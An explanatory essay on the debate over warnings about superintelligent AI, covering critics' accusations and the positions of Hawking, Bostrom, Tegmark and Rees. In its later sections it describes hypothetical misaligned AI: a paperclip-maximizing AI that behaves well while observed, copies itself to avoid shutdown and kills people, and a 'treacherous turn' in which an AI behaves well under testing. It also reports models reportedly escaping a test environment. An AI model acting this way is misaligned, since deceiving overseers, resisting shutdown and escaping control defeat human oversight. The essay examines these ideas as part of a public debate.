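# Are the warnings about superintelligent AI a publicity stunt, alarmism or a response to real risk?

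## What is the dispute about?

Since 2014, prominent scientists and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or cripple it permanently once it becomes more capable than people. Leaders of large AI companies now give similar warnings about the technology they build and sell, which has made many people suspicious of the whole subject. Some critics think the warnings are advertising, or a tactic to get laws that suit the companies. Others think they distract from harm that AI already does, or that they are alarmist.

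All four men earned their reputations in other fields. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, devised the "simulation argument" about the odds that our world is a computer simulation. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on cosmology and proposed that the physical universe is a mathematical structure. Hawking, who died in 2018, worked out that black holes should emit radiation, and reached millions of readers with *A Brief History of Time*. Rees, a British astrophysicist, was Astronomer Royal for three decades and is a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

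### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Unlike a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, an AGI could draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and plan a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a competent professional.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field that matters. Chess programs have had that kind of lead over the world champion for years, but only at chess. A superintelligence would also have it in science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compared our position to that of chimpanzees, who probably could not give all the right answers if asked how humans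 could wipe them out. This is why people who give these warnings are often vague about how a superintelligence could wipe us out. The vagueness is also part of what irritates critics, since a threat is hard to test if nobody can describe it.

Writers use the term "AGI" loosely. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses it for a machine that exceeds people in virtually any intellectual domain, which is closer to superintelligence. So two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may have different machines in mind.

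An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's population, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if it killed no one. Informally, people call such a catastrophe "doom" and their guess at its probability "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, so two people's figures may refer to different outcomes.

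Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Suppose a company tells an AI system to reduce the number of customer complaints, and the system disables the complaints form. It has followed the instruction literally without doing what the company wanted. Steinberg, in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, retells an extreme case, Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment in which a program told to make as many paperclips as possible turns all matter on Earth, including people, into paperclips. Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, reports that some researchers think the machine learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder, and that the danger grows once AI can outsmart the people trying to align it.

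The warnings are mostly about machines that do not exist yet. Russell told AFP that the existential fears do not concern current systems, and that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk for the next year or two. Axios cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Most people who give the warnings therefore agree with the objection that present chatbots could not kill everybody.

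### Four accusations

Critics often make several accusations in the same article. It is worth pulling them apart, because different evidence bears on each.

Some critics see AI companies' warnings of extinction as advertising, because the warnings also make the product sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that very highly valued companies need to be selling very powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine able to end civilization. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that such stories win press coverage and impress investors. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for this kind of criticism, which both draws on hype and adds to it.

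To test this, one would want to know whether money or customers really do follow the warnings, whether the speaker had anything to sell when he first gave his, and what he gave up by speaking. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, relies partly on dates. He notes, for example, that Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. Such dates are evidence about a speaker's intentions, but they don't show that the warnings fail to sell anything. They also don't refute Serazio's version of the charge, because he thinks the talk of doom is part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone means it to be.

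Another accusation is that companies issue the warnings to get rules that suit them. In one version, they want self-regulation, which means writing and enforcing their own rules, and argue that only the experts who understand the danger can manage it. In the other, they want regulatory capture, which means public rules that come to serve the companies they were meant to restrain, such as a licence that only the three or four richest developers could afford. Alexander, who rejects the accusation, calls regulatory capture the most popular of the cynical explanations.

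Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, notes that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. The timing alone is weak evidence of a publicity stunt, because a person who sincerely believed in the danger would also ask for rules when giving the warning. Better evidence would be what each speaker asked for, whom the rules would burden, and whether a company that publicly called for regulation lobbied against the strict version of a bill.

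Some critics also call the warnings a distraction. They usually argue, as the AFP explainer reports, that talk of extinction crowds out more pressing problems such as job losses and machines that discriminate against minorities. Marx would put environmental damage first among these problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) contains a milder version of the argument, that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but more urgent harms should come first, especially while researchers are short of resources.

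The charge that warnings about extinction take limited attention away from AI's other harms is a claim about the warnings' effects, so it doesn't depend on whether the speakers are honest or the danger is real. Researchers could test it by comparing news coverage, research money and legislators' time before and after a wave of warnings, or by asking whether people who worry about extinction worry less about discrimination and jobs. If concern about all of AI's harms rises and falls together, the charge is wrong.

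Finally, critics say that the warnings are exaggerated. Lind (2026) makes this accusation in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. An article in Scientific American presents the refutable hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at USNW Canberra, instead objects to percentage predictions of doom, which he told AFP are "absolutely unscientific". He said that the situation is still controllable, though he also wants governments to regulate.

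Abbass and the *Scientific American* article criticize different parts of the warnings, so different evidence bears on each criticism. The hypothesis about human resilience concerns the danger itself, and research on pathogens, weapons and the abilities of AI systems could support or weaken it. The complaint about percentages concerns the confidence expressed in the warnings. A warning is alarmist if it is given with more confidence or urgency than the evidence supports, even if the danger is real. If the evidence supported a 5 percent chance of extinction, a person who called extinction certain would be exaggerating greatly, but the risk would still be enormous.

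### Motive and truth

The accusations of advertising and seeking favourable rules are mainly about people's motives for giving the warnings. Whether a superintelligence could destroy humanity does not depend on those motives.

A mechanic tells a customer that her brakes are worn out, and he earns money if she believes him. Her brother, who earns nothing and is sincerely worried, tells her that a rattle under the bonnet means the engine is about to fail. The mechanic may well be right about the brakes despite his financial interest, and her brother may have mistaken a loose heat shield for engine trouble. She finds out by having someone take a wheel off and look under the bonnet.

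Motive does matter, though, and the example shows roughly how much. Suppose that one in five cars of that age has worn brakes. A careful mechanic reports worn brakes in 95 percent of the cars that have them and in 5 percent of the cars that don't. His report raises the probability from 20 percent to about 83 percent (0.19 divided by the sum of 0.19 and 0.04). A crooked mechanic tells all his customers that their brakes are worn, so his report is worthless as evidence and the probability stays at 20 percent. It doesn't fall below 20 percent, because his dishonesty doesn't make the brakes any safer.

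So discovering a bad motive removes a reason to believe a warning, but it doesn't give a reason to think the warning false. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim as false because of its source. Sincerity alone doesn't make a warning good evidence either. The brother believes what he says, but his warning is evidence of danger only if he would have kept quiet about a harmless rattle.

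Several writers on both sides of the dispute accept that the speakers' motives are a separate question from whether the danger is real. Serazio says that the risks and the commercial rewards can both be real. In his Jacobin essay, Seymour does not doubt that the Anthropic researchers who speak of extinction believe it, but he thinks they are mistaken because, in his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. His charge of criti-hype therefore doesn't depend on anyone lying. Alexander tries to show that the stories about corporate motives are false. If he succeeds, he has mostly shown that the speakers mean what they say, and the danger still has to be argued on other grounds. His evidence that AI researchers without company ties are also concerned does go further, because their opinion carries some information about the technology itself.

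Many Americans also seem to keep the two questions apart. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47 percent of the sample must therefore be in both groups. A *Politico* poll of over 2,000 adults earlier the same month asked about motive directly. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 26 percent thought that AI leaders were giving the warnings as a marketing stunt, while about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Such polls show what people believe but are very weak evidence of what AI will do.

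### Why the dispute returned in September 2026

The immediate cause of the dispute was a post on X by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was resigning from Anthropic. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, and colleagues who were staying at the company publicly backed him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, to far smaller audiences. He thinks Coxon's post drew more attention because the political climate had changed.

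Public opinion in the United States turned against data centers, the large computing sites that AI needs, in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. Two OpenAI models had reportedly broken out of a closed test environment, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies responded with an open letter urging the US government to support ways of controlling how fast AI advances. Republican and Democratic politicians took up the warning within about two days. Anthropic and OpenAI also expected to sell shares to the public soon, which strengthened the accusation that the warnings were advertising just as the warnings reached their largest audience.

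Lichtenberg adds another explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason either to dismiss him or to believe him over the people who said the same thing earlier and were ignored.

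The science writer Philip Ball was also struck by how old the claims were. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he names Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Hawking's regular prophecies among the earlier examples. He also says the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. That may fairly describe the debate in September 2026, but it fits the earlier examples less well, because neither Bostrom nor Hawking ran an AI company.

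## What did Bostrom, Hawking, Tegmark and Rees say?

Ball is right that the warnings are old. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end, and a year later Rees gave civilization even odds of surviving the century. Hawking and Tegmark began discussing the subject publicly in 2014. The four have asked for very different things, from more research to a worldwide ban, though people often quote them as if they agreed. Bostrom now argues that building superintelligence fairly soon could be good for most people alive.

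### Stephen Hawking

In May 2014, while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Hawking, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) in *The Independent*. The headline began with Hawking's name. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

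Most of their argument was about what is possible. They pointed out that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good, who wrote about it in 1965. They called such an explosive transition possible but put no probability on it. For a time scale, they offered only "the coming decades" and an analogy to aliens who send word that they will arrive in a few decades. We would not just tell the aliens to call when they got here, they argued, but that was more or less how the world was treating AI.

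In the same article, Hawking and his co-authors were enthusiastic about AI. They thought that because everything civilization has to offer comes from human intelligence, nobody could predict what people might achieve with much more of it, and they suggested an end to war, disease and poverty. Before discussing superintelligence, they also described the nearer dangers of weapons that choose their own targets and an economy that produces both great wealth and great dislocation.

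Their requests were modest. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the risks outside non-profit institutes, of which they named four, and they asked readers to think about what they could do to improve the odds. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) described the article as a call for more research. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to one of the four institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which mentioned this when it publicized the article. Tegmark had just helped to found another. The short biographies printed under the article list only academic posts, books and prizes. So the authors had a small interest in the subject, through research grants, but none of them was selling AI.

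Hawking made his most famous remark on AI that December. According to BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, an interviewer asked him about his new speech system, which involved a basic form of AI, and he answered that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The headlines left out what he said just before that. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes the longer answer, in which he first says that the primitive AI we already have has "proved very useful". He also spoke of many benefits from new technology, according to a note that accompanied the video, BBC's *Stephen Hawking*.

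The longer answer is also less cautious than the famous sentence. Hawking said that AI *could* end the human race, but that once humans developed it, it *would* "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. In May he and his co-authors had only called that process possible. A critic accusing Hawking of alarmism would do better to quote this part, because Hawking gave no evidence for the stronger claim.

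Hawking became a little more specific over the next few years. At a conference in London in 2015, he predicted that computers would overtake humans within 100 years and said that people would need to make sure the computers' goals matched ours. In October 2016, at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that we did not yet know which. He hoped AI would help undo some of the damage that industrialization had done to nature. He also warned of autonomous weapons and new ways for a few people to oppress the many, both of which are dangers from humans who control AI.

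*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. His family and colleagues finished it from his archive. The chapter on AI reuses passages from the 2014 article and contains the clearest statement of what he feared. He wrote that the real risk is competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but will drown them if their anthill is in the valley to be flooded, and Hawking wanted humanity to avoid ending up in the ants' position. This is a short version of Bostrom's argument, and quite different from the *Terminator* comparison that reporters attached to Hawking's interview.

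Hawking doesn't seem to have ever put a number on the danger, and he never called for a halt to AI research.

### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" introduced the term now used throughout the dispute. He listed a couple of dozen such risks, including "badly programmed superintelligence", nuclear war, engineered disease and the misuse of nanotechnology. His example of badly programmed superintelligence was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator to do it, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He called this his subjective opinion, and the figure covered all the causes together, with no date attached.

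A year later, Bostrom (2003) focused on superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He called it the most important invention anyone would ever make, since it would then do the inventing. Because it might become "unstoppably powerful", he argued, its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations from the start. He still thought that developing it as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimize the overall risk, because a friendly superintelligence could protect us from other dangerous technologies such as nanotechnology.

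Nick Bostrom became famous for *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argued that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if people build a superintelligence before working out how to control it. He compared humanity to many small children, each playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but at least one of the others is bound to press the button. So instead of a ban, he called for many more talented people to work on the control problem, and for a commitment to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

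Bostrom was less certain in *Superintelligence* than the book's reputation suggests. In the preface he wrote that many of its points were "probably wrong", though he thought the existing alternatives were worse. Relying on surveys of researchers, he concluded that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said he had wanted the book to draw attention to the idea that success in AI might be the most important event in human history and could carry an existential risk, and to make some progress on the problem.

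In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines the opposite outcome, in which people have built superintelligence safely and governed it well. He asks what would give a human life meaning if machines could do everything better, including the things people do to keep busy. The book doesn't retract his warnings, since a person can worry that superintelligence will go badly and still think about how to live if it goes well. It also showed readers how much he thought humanity stood to gain.

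His interviews became more hopeful in the same period. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports on one he gave to *The London Standard* that year. He said the world seemed to be on track towards AGI ("It's all happening now") and he was impressed by the speed. "The goal is full unemployment," he added, meaning a society where nobody has to work for a living. He said that if things went well, people would look back on 2025 and shudder at how we lived.

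In that interview he also named four unsolved problems: aligning AI, governing it so that people don't use it for evil, respecting the interests of digital minds if some AI systems turn out to have moral status, and making sure that our superintelligence gets along with any others that may exist in the universe. In 2019 he had called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. When the *Standard*'s interviewer asked whether he still thought so, he treated a future without superintelligence as a loss, saying that humanity might destroy itself in some other way first and never "get the chance to try our luck with superintelligence".

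In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues partly against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that a superintelligence might be able to cure. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he thinks it is more like the decision facing a patient with severe heart disease, for whom having an operation and going without it are both dangerous.

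Bostrom concludes that, even on very pessimistic assumptions about AI, people alive today can expect to live longer if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon. In his simplest model, this holds unless the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is above about 97 percent.

How far this departs from his earlier work depends on whose interests he is counting. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, only people who already exist matter. On an impersonal view, everyone who might live in the future matters too, so extinction is enormously worse than eight billion deaths, and it can be worth waiting a long time to make AI a little safer even if everyone now alive dies of old age in the meantime. Bostrom made the impersonal argument in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", and he ended *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority,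 "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In the 2026 paper he uses only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

Most of Bostrom's apparent reversal comes from asking a different question. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned readers that he had left out other important factors, including the perspective of minimizing existential risk, and admitted that he might never write that part. Quoting the paper as his considered verdict that humanity should take the gamble therefore overstates what he claimed. Still, he chose to publish this side of the argument after twenty years of writing mostly about the need to reduce existential risk.

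Bostrom has not withdrawn the warning. The paper still describes the risks from AI as unprecedented and includes catastrophic misalignment among them. But he says it is "far from certain" that everyone would die if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence. This doesn't contradict his 2014 book, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors, but it separates him from Yudkowsky and Soares, who think everyone would almost certainly die.

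Bostrom's practical advice has become more definite. He recommends moving quickly until AGI exists, then being prepared to pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He argues that safety researchers today have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like. Once they have such a system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them, so he expects a few months then to improve safety more than a few months now. After a while the easy problems run out and further waiting achieves less. In many of his models the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

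Bostrom considers several kinds of pause and prefers the most limited, in which a developer that is ahead uses its lead to take extra precautions. This pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but the lead is now only a few months, and it isn't clear who has it. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer but might exempt the military, which would push AI towards destructive uses and secrecy. An international prohibition could close that loophole, but if it worked, AI development would stop everywhere and a temporary ban might become permanent, which Bostrom considers a disaster in its own right. He is more favourable to a limited deal in which, for instance, the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check.

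Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which campaigns for a pause could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps forward dangerously when it ends. Or if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing them, which would make it harder for later warnings that deserve a hearing to get one. Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody directly controls the timing of AI. That reservation is important, but a slogan like "swift to harbor" will probably reach more people.

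### Max Tegmark

Tegmark has moved in the other direction. He founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and three others, and has used it mainly to organize open letters. In those letters, the institute first asked for research and, ten years later, for a ban.

The first letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where the institute brought AI researchers together with people who worried about AI. The signatories recommended more research to make AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hawking and many leading AI researchers. The letter's sentence about the huge potential benefits comes almost word for word from the *Independent* article of the year before. The article's sentence about AI being the last event in human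 history is left out, and the letter has the phrase "potential pitfalls" instead, probably because so many researchers wouldn't have signed otherwise. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, which it distributed as research grants.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark sorted living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. Bacteria can redesign nothing within a lifetime. Humans can redesign their "software", for example by learning a new language. Life 3.0 could also redesign its hardware, so it would no longer have to wait for evolution. He described a dozen possible futures with superintelligence, some of them pleasant. In one, a benevolent machine runs the world, and in another, humans keep a superintelligence as a slave. He wanted readers to discuss which future they preferred. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in decades, in centuries or never, and he treated confident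 predictions either way as myths.

By March 2023 he was in much more of a hurry. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. It proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking that the labs followed them. It also asked for new regulators, a way to tell real from synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

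More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when it became public, and the total later passed 30,000. No leading company agreed to pause. The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general, and they asked about machines spreading propaganda and taking fulfilling jobs before they asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilization. Much of the press coverage left out these points and treated the letter as being about extinction.

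In May 2025 Tegmark told *The Guardian* that by his calculations there was a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, a far more confident claim than anything in *Life 3.0*. He wanted AI companies to do such calculations themselves before building one, as the physicist Arthur Compton had done before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark's figure depends heavily on his assumptions, and nobody can check it the way the physicists could check theirs, because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and there is no comparable theory of superintelligence.

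On 22 October 2025 the institute published its "Statement on Superintelligence". In a single sentence, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had more than 800 signatories at first and more than 100,000 by the end of the year. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and, from opposite ends of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

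Bostrom argued against something very close to this a few months later. He objected that it is hard to write safety conditions precisely enough for a regulator to apply them, and "broad scientific consensus" is a good example, since nobody has said how broad it must be. He also thought a ban would be more likely to become permanent if it grew out of a political movement that stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. Tegmark's supporters can answer that Bostrom's short pause requires somebody to stop exactly when stopping costs the most money, and that no company agreed to stop in 2023, when it would have cost much less. Neither man has a good answer to the other's objection. Their disagreement is evidence against the idea that the well-known warnings belong to a single coordinated campaign, at least in what they demand.

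### Martin Rees

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees wrote that he thought the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilization would survive to the end of the century. This forecast, his best known, covers all causes together, not just AI. It also isn't an estimate of existential risk, because civilization can collapse without humans dying out. Rees has said that he put a question mark after his title, that the British publisher removed it, and that the American publisher then changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

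In the book, Rees discusses machines that surpass humans, but he gives much more weight to biology. He feared that a small group, or even one person, would soon be able to cause a catastrophe that had once required an army, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. He also feared that a mistake in a laboratory could do the same. He bet $1,000 that an act of bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020.

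In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. AI was one of its main subjects from the start, along with engineered pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage. Rees argued that universities and governments spend much effort on small, familiar risks, such as plane crashes and carcinogens in food, and very little on unfamiliar ones that could be far worse. He thought that even a tiny reduction in the chance of such a catastrophe would easily repay the cost of a few dozen researchers, an argument that holds even if a machine takeover is unlikely.

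He does seem to think it unlikely, at least for some time. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, he has repeatedly said that he worries less about a superintelligence taking over than about our growing dependence on global computer networks. A fault or a cyberattack could bring down an electricity grid or the internet, and the failure could spread across countries. This could happen without any machine having goals of its own or being especially clever. In *On the Future* (2018), he also objected to leaving decisions about people to algorithms that nobody can explain. Someone sent to prison or refused a loan should be able to find out why and contest the decision.

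In the very long run, though, Rees expects more from machines than most people who fear them do. He has written that human thought will be a brief precursor to the more powerful, inorganic minds of a post-human era, which he imagines spreading far beyond the Earth over millions or billions of years. He doesn't present this as a tragedy. He points out that evolution favoured aggression in animals because it helped them survive, and that electronic minds need not inherit it. Bostrom would say this isn't much comfort, because a machine could destroy us in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal without being aggressive.

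Rees wants international bodies for biotechnology and AI, modelled on the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and systems that keep working when one part fails. He doubts that rules alone will be enough, and has compared enforcing them worldwide to enforcing drug laws. Of the four, he is the hardest to accuse of using superintelligence to distract people from more ordinary dangers, because he mostly talks about those.

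| | Main fear | Confidence | Time scale | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking | AI that improves itself and has goals unlike ours | "Could" end humanity; no figure | Computers overtake humans within 100 years (2015) | Research on avoiding the risks |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence that nobody has worked out how to control | At least 25 percent for all existential risks (2002); catastrophe a plausible default without control (2014) | Fairly sizeable chance of human-level AI by mid-century (2014); on track now (2025) | Work on control first (2014); fast progress to AGI, then perhaps a short pause (2026) |
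| Tegmark | Companies racing to build AI they can't control | 90 percent that highly advanced AI would be an existential threat (2025) | Decades, centuries or never (2017); urgent since 2023 | Research (2015), a six-month pause (2023), a conditional ban (2025) |
| Rees | Engineered pathogens, misuse and fragile networks | Even odds at best for civilization, from all causes (2003) | By 2100 | International oversight, resilient systems, decisions people can contest |

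## How could a superintelligent AI threaten humanity?

Hawking's remark about the ants gives the conclusion of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* but leaves out most of the steps. The argument requires a very capable machine, conscious or not, that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend and that nobody can stop.

A sceptical essay, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, asks what would actually have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat instead of a hypothetical one. Bostrom's answer comes down to five premises:

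1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. People may build it soon, or it may arrive so fast that they have little time to react.
3. Its goals may not be ours.
4. Most goals give an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. Such an AI could prevail over people who tried to stop it.

If all five are true and nobody has solved the alignment problem by then, the outcome could be catastrophic.

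In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards even when circumstances change. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of checkmate, whether or not it feels anything about winning.

People who accept the argument disagree about its strength. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that we should expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's methods. Bostrom's conclusion that the outcome *could* be catastrophic needs much less support and is enough to justify research and precautions.

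Some of the premises raise mainly conceptual questions, such as whether a very intelligent mind could have a silly goal and whether an agent with that goal would have a reason to keep running. Others raise empirical questions, such as when superintelligence will arrive and whether it could defeat us. The premise about goals raises both kinds, because a philosopher can show that an AI could have almost any goal, but only experiments can show which goals a company's training methods produce.

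### The paperclip maker

In Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, the owner of a factory tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it does what he hoped, finding cheaper wire, repairing the machines and doubling production. But the goal has no limit, and the AI works out that its owner will one day have enough paperclips and switch it off, which would stop it from making more. So it behaves well while he is watching and puts copies of itself on other computers. It also finds ways to get the money, energy and metal it needs. Eventually it kills people, because they use land and energy, might still interfere, and contain atoms that it could use.

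Asking for exactly a million paperclips may not help. Bostrom points out that the AI could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep using more resources to check.

Stuart Russell describes the general problem mathematically. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize this. A navigation program designed only to minimize travel time would choose a route that saved one minute, however much it raised the risk of a crash. A more powerful system could do far more harm if its objective omitted something that people need to live.

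The paperclip story illustrates how such a failure could happen, but it doesn't show that the failure is likely. Bostrom assumes that the AI is superintelligent, that its owner gives it one unlimited goal and that it can overcome all resistance. Developers train today's language models on enormous amounts of text, mostly by people, and then reward the answers and actions that score well, rather than writing a goal into them.

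The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that such stories refute themselves. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he says the stories depend on humans who are gifted enough to design an omnipotent AI but would give it control of the universe without testing it, and on an AI that can rearrange matter at will but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. A robot told to "kill the light" would shoot it only in a television comedy, he argues, because understanding what people intend is part of intelligence.

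In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already answered the point about misunderstanding. He wrote that the AI may understand perfectly well that its makers meant something else, but its goal is still the one they gave it. Similarly, we know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and many of us use contraception anyway.

Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, make it more concretely in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that if a robot sent to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good reason to expect developers to catch crude failures, but a weaker one in the case Bostrom worried about most, which he called a "treacherous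 turn", where the AI understands that it is being tested and behaves well until it no longer has to.

### Is superintelligence possible?

Even some sceptics find this the easiest premise to accept. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski begins *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk against the idea, by stating Bostrom's case as fairly as he can. Thinking minds exist and appear to consist of ordinary matter, so people could in principle build one. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but evolution just had no direct path to the motorcycle. Intelligence probably has a limit too, but we have no reason to think we are near it. Ceglowski says that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out.

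Brundage (2015) reviews Bostrom's book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* and lists some of the advantages Bostrom thought a digital mind would have. Its owners could copy it, edit it, and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom also borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky, who thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

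Pinker objects to ranking idiots, Einstein and machines on a single scale of intelligence. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with the knowledge to pursue particular goals in a particular domain. Finding food, recognizing a face and simulating the climate are different problems that need different knowledge. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. Pinker compares fear of superintelligent AI to fear that jet planes will seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

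Pinker debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) reports that Pinker complained that people treat intelligence as "an undefined superpower" instead of a mechanism that can do some things and not others. Aaronson replied that we would seem to have superpowers to someone from a few centuries ago, since we can summon any of several billion people onto a handheld screen. But the example also supports Pinker, because our brains are hardly better than those of people in 1700, and we owe the telephone to knowledge that many people built up slowly.

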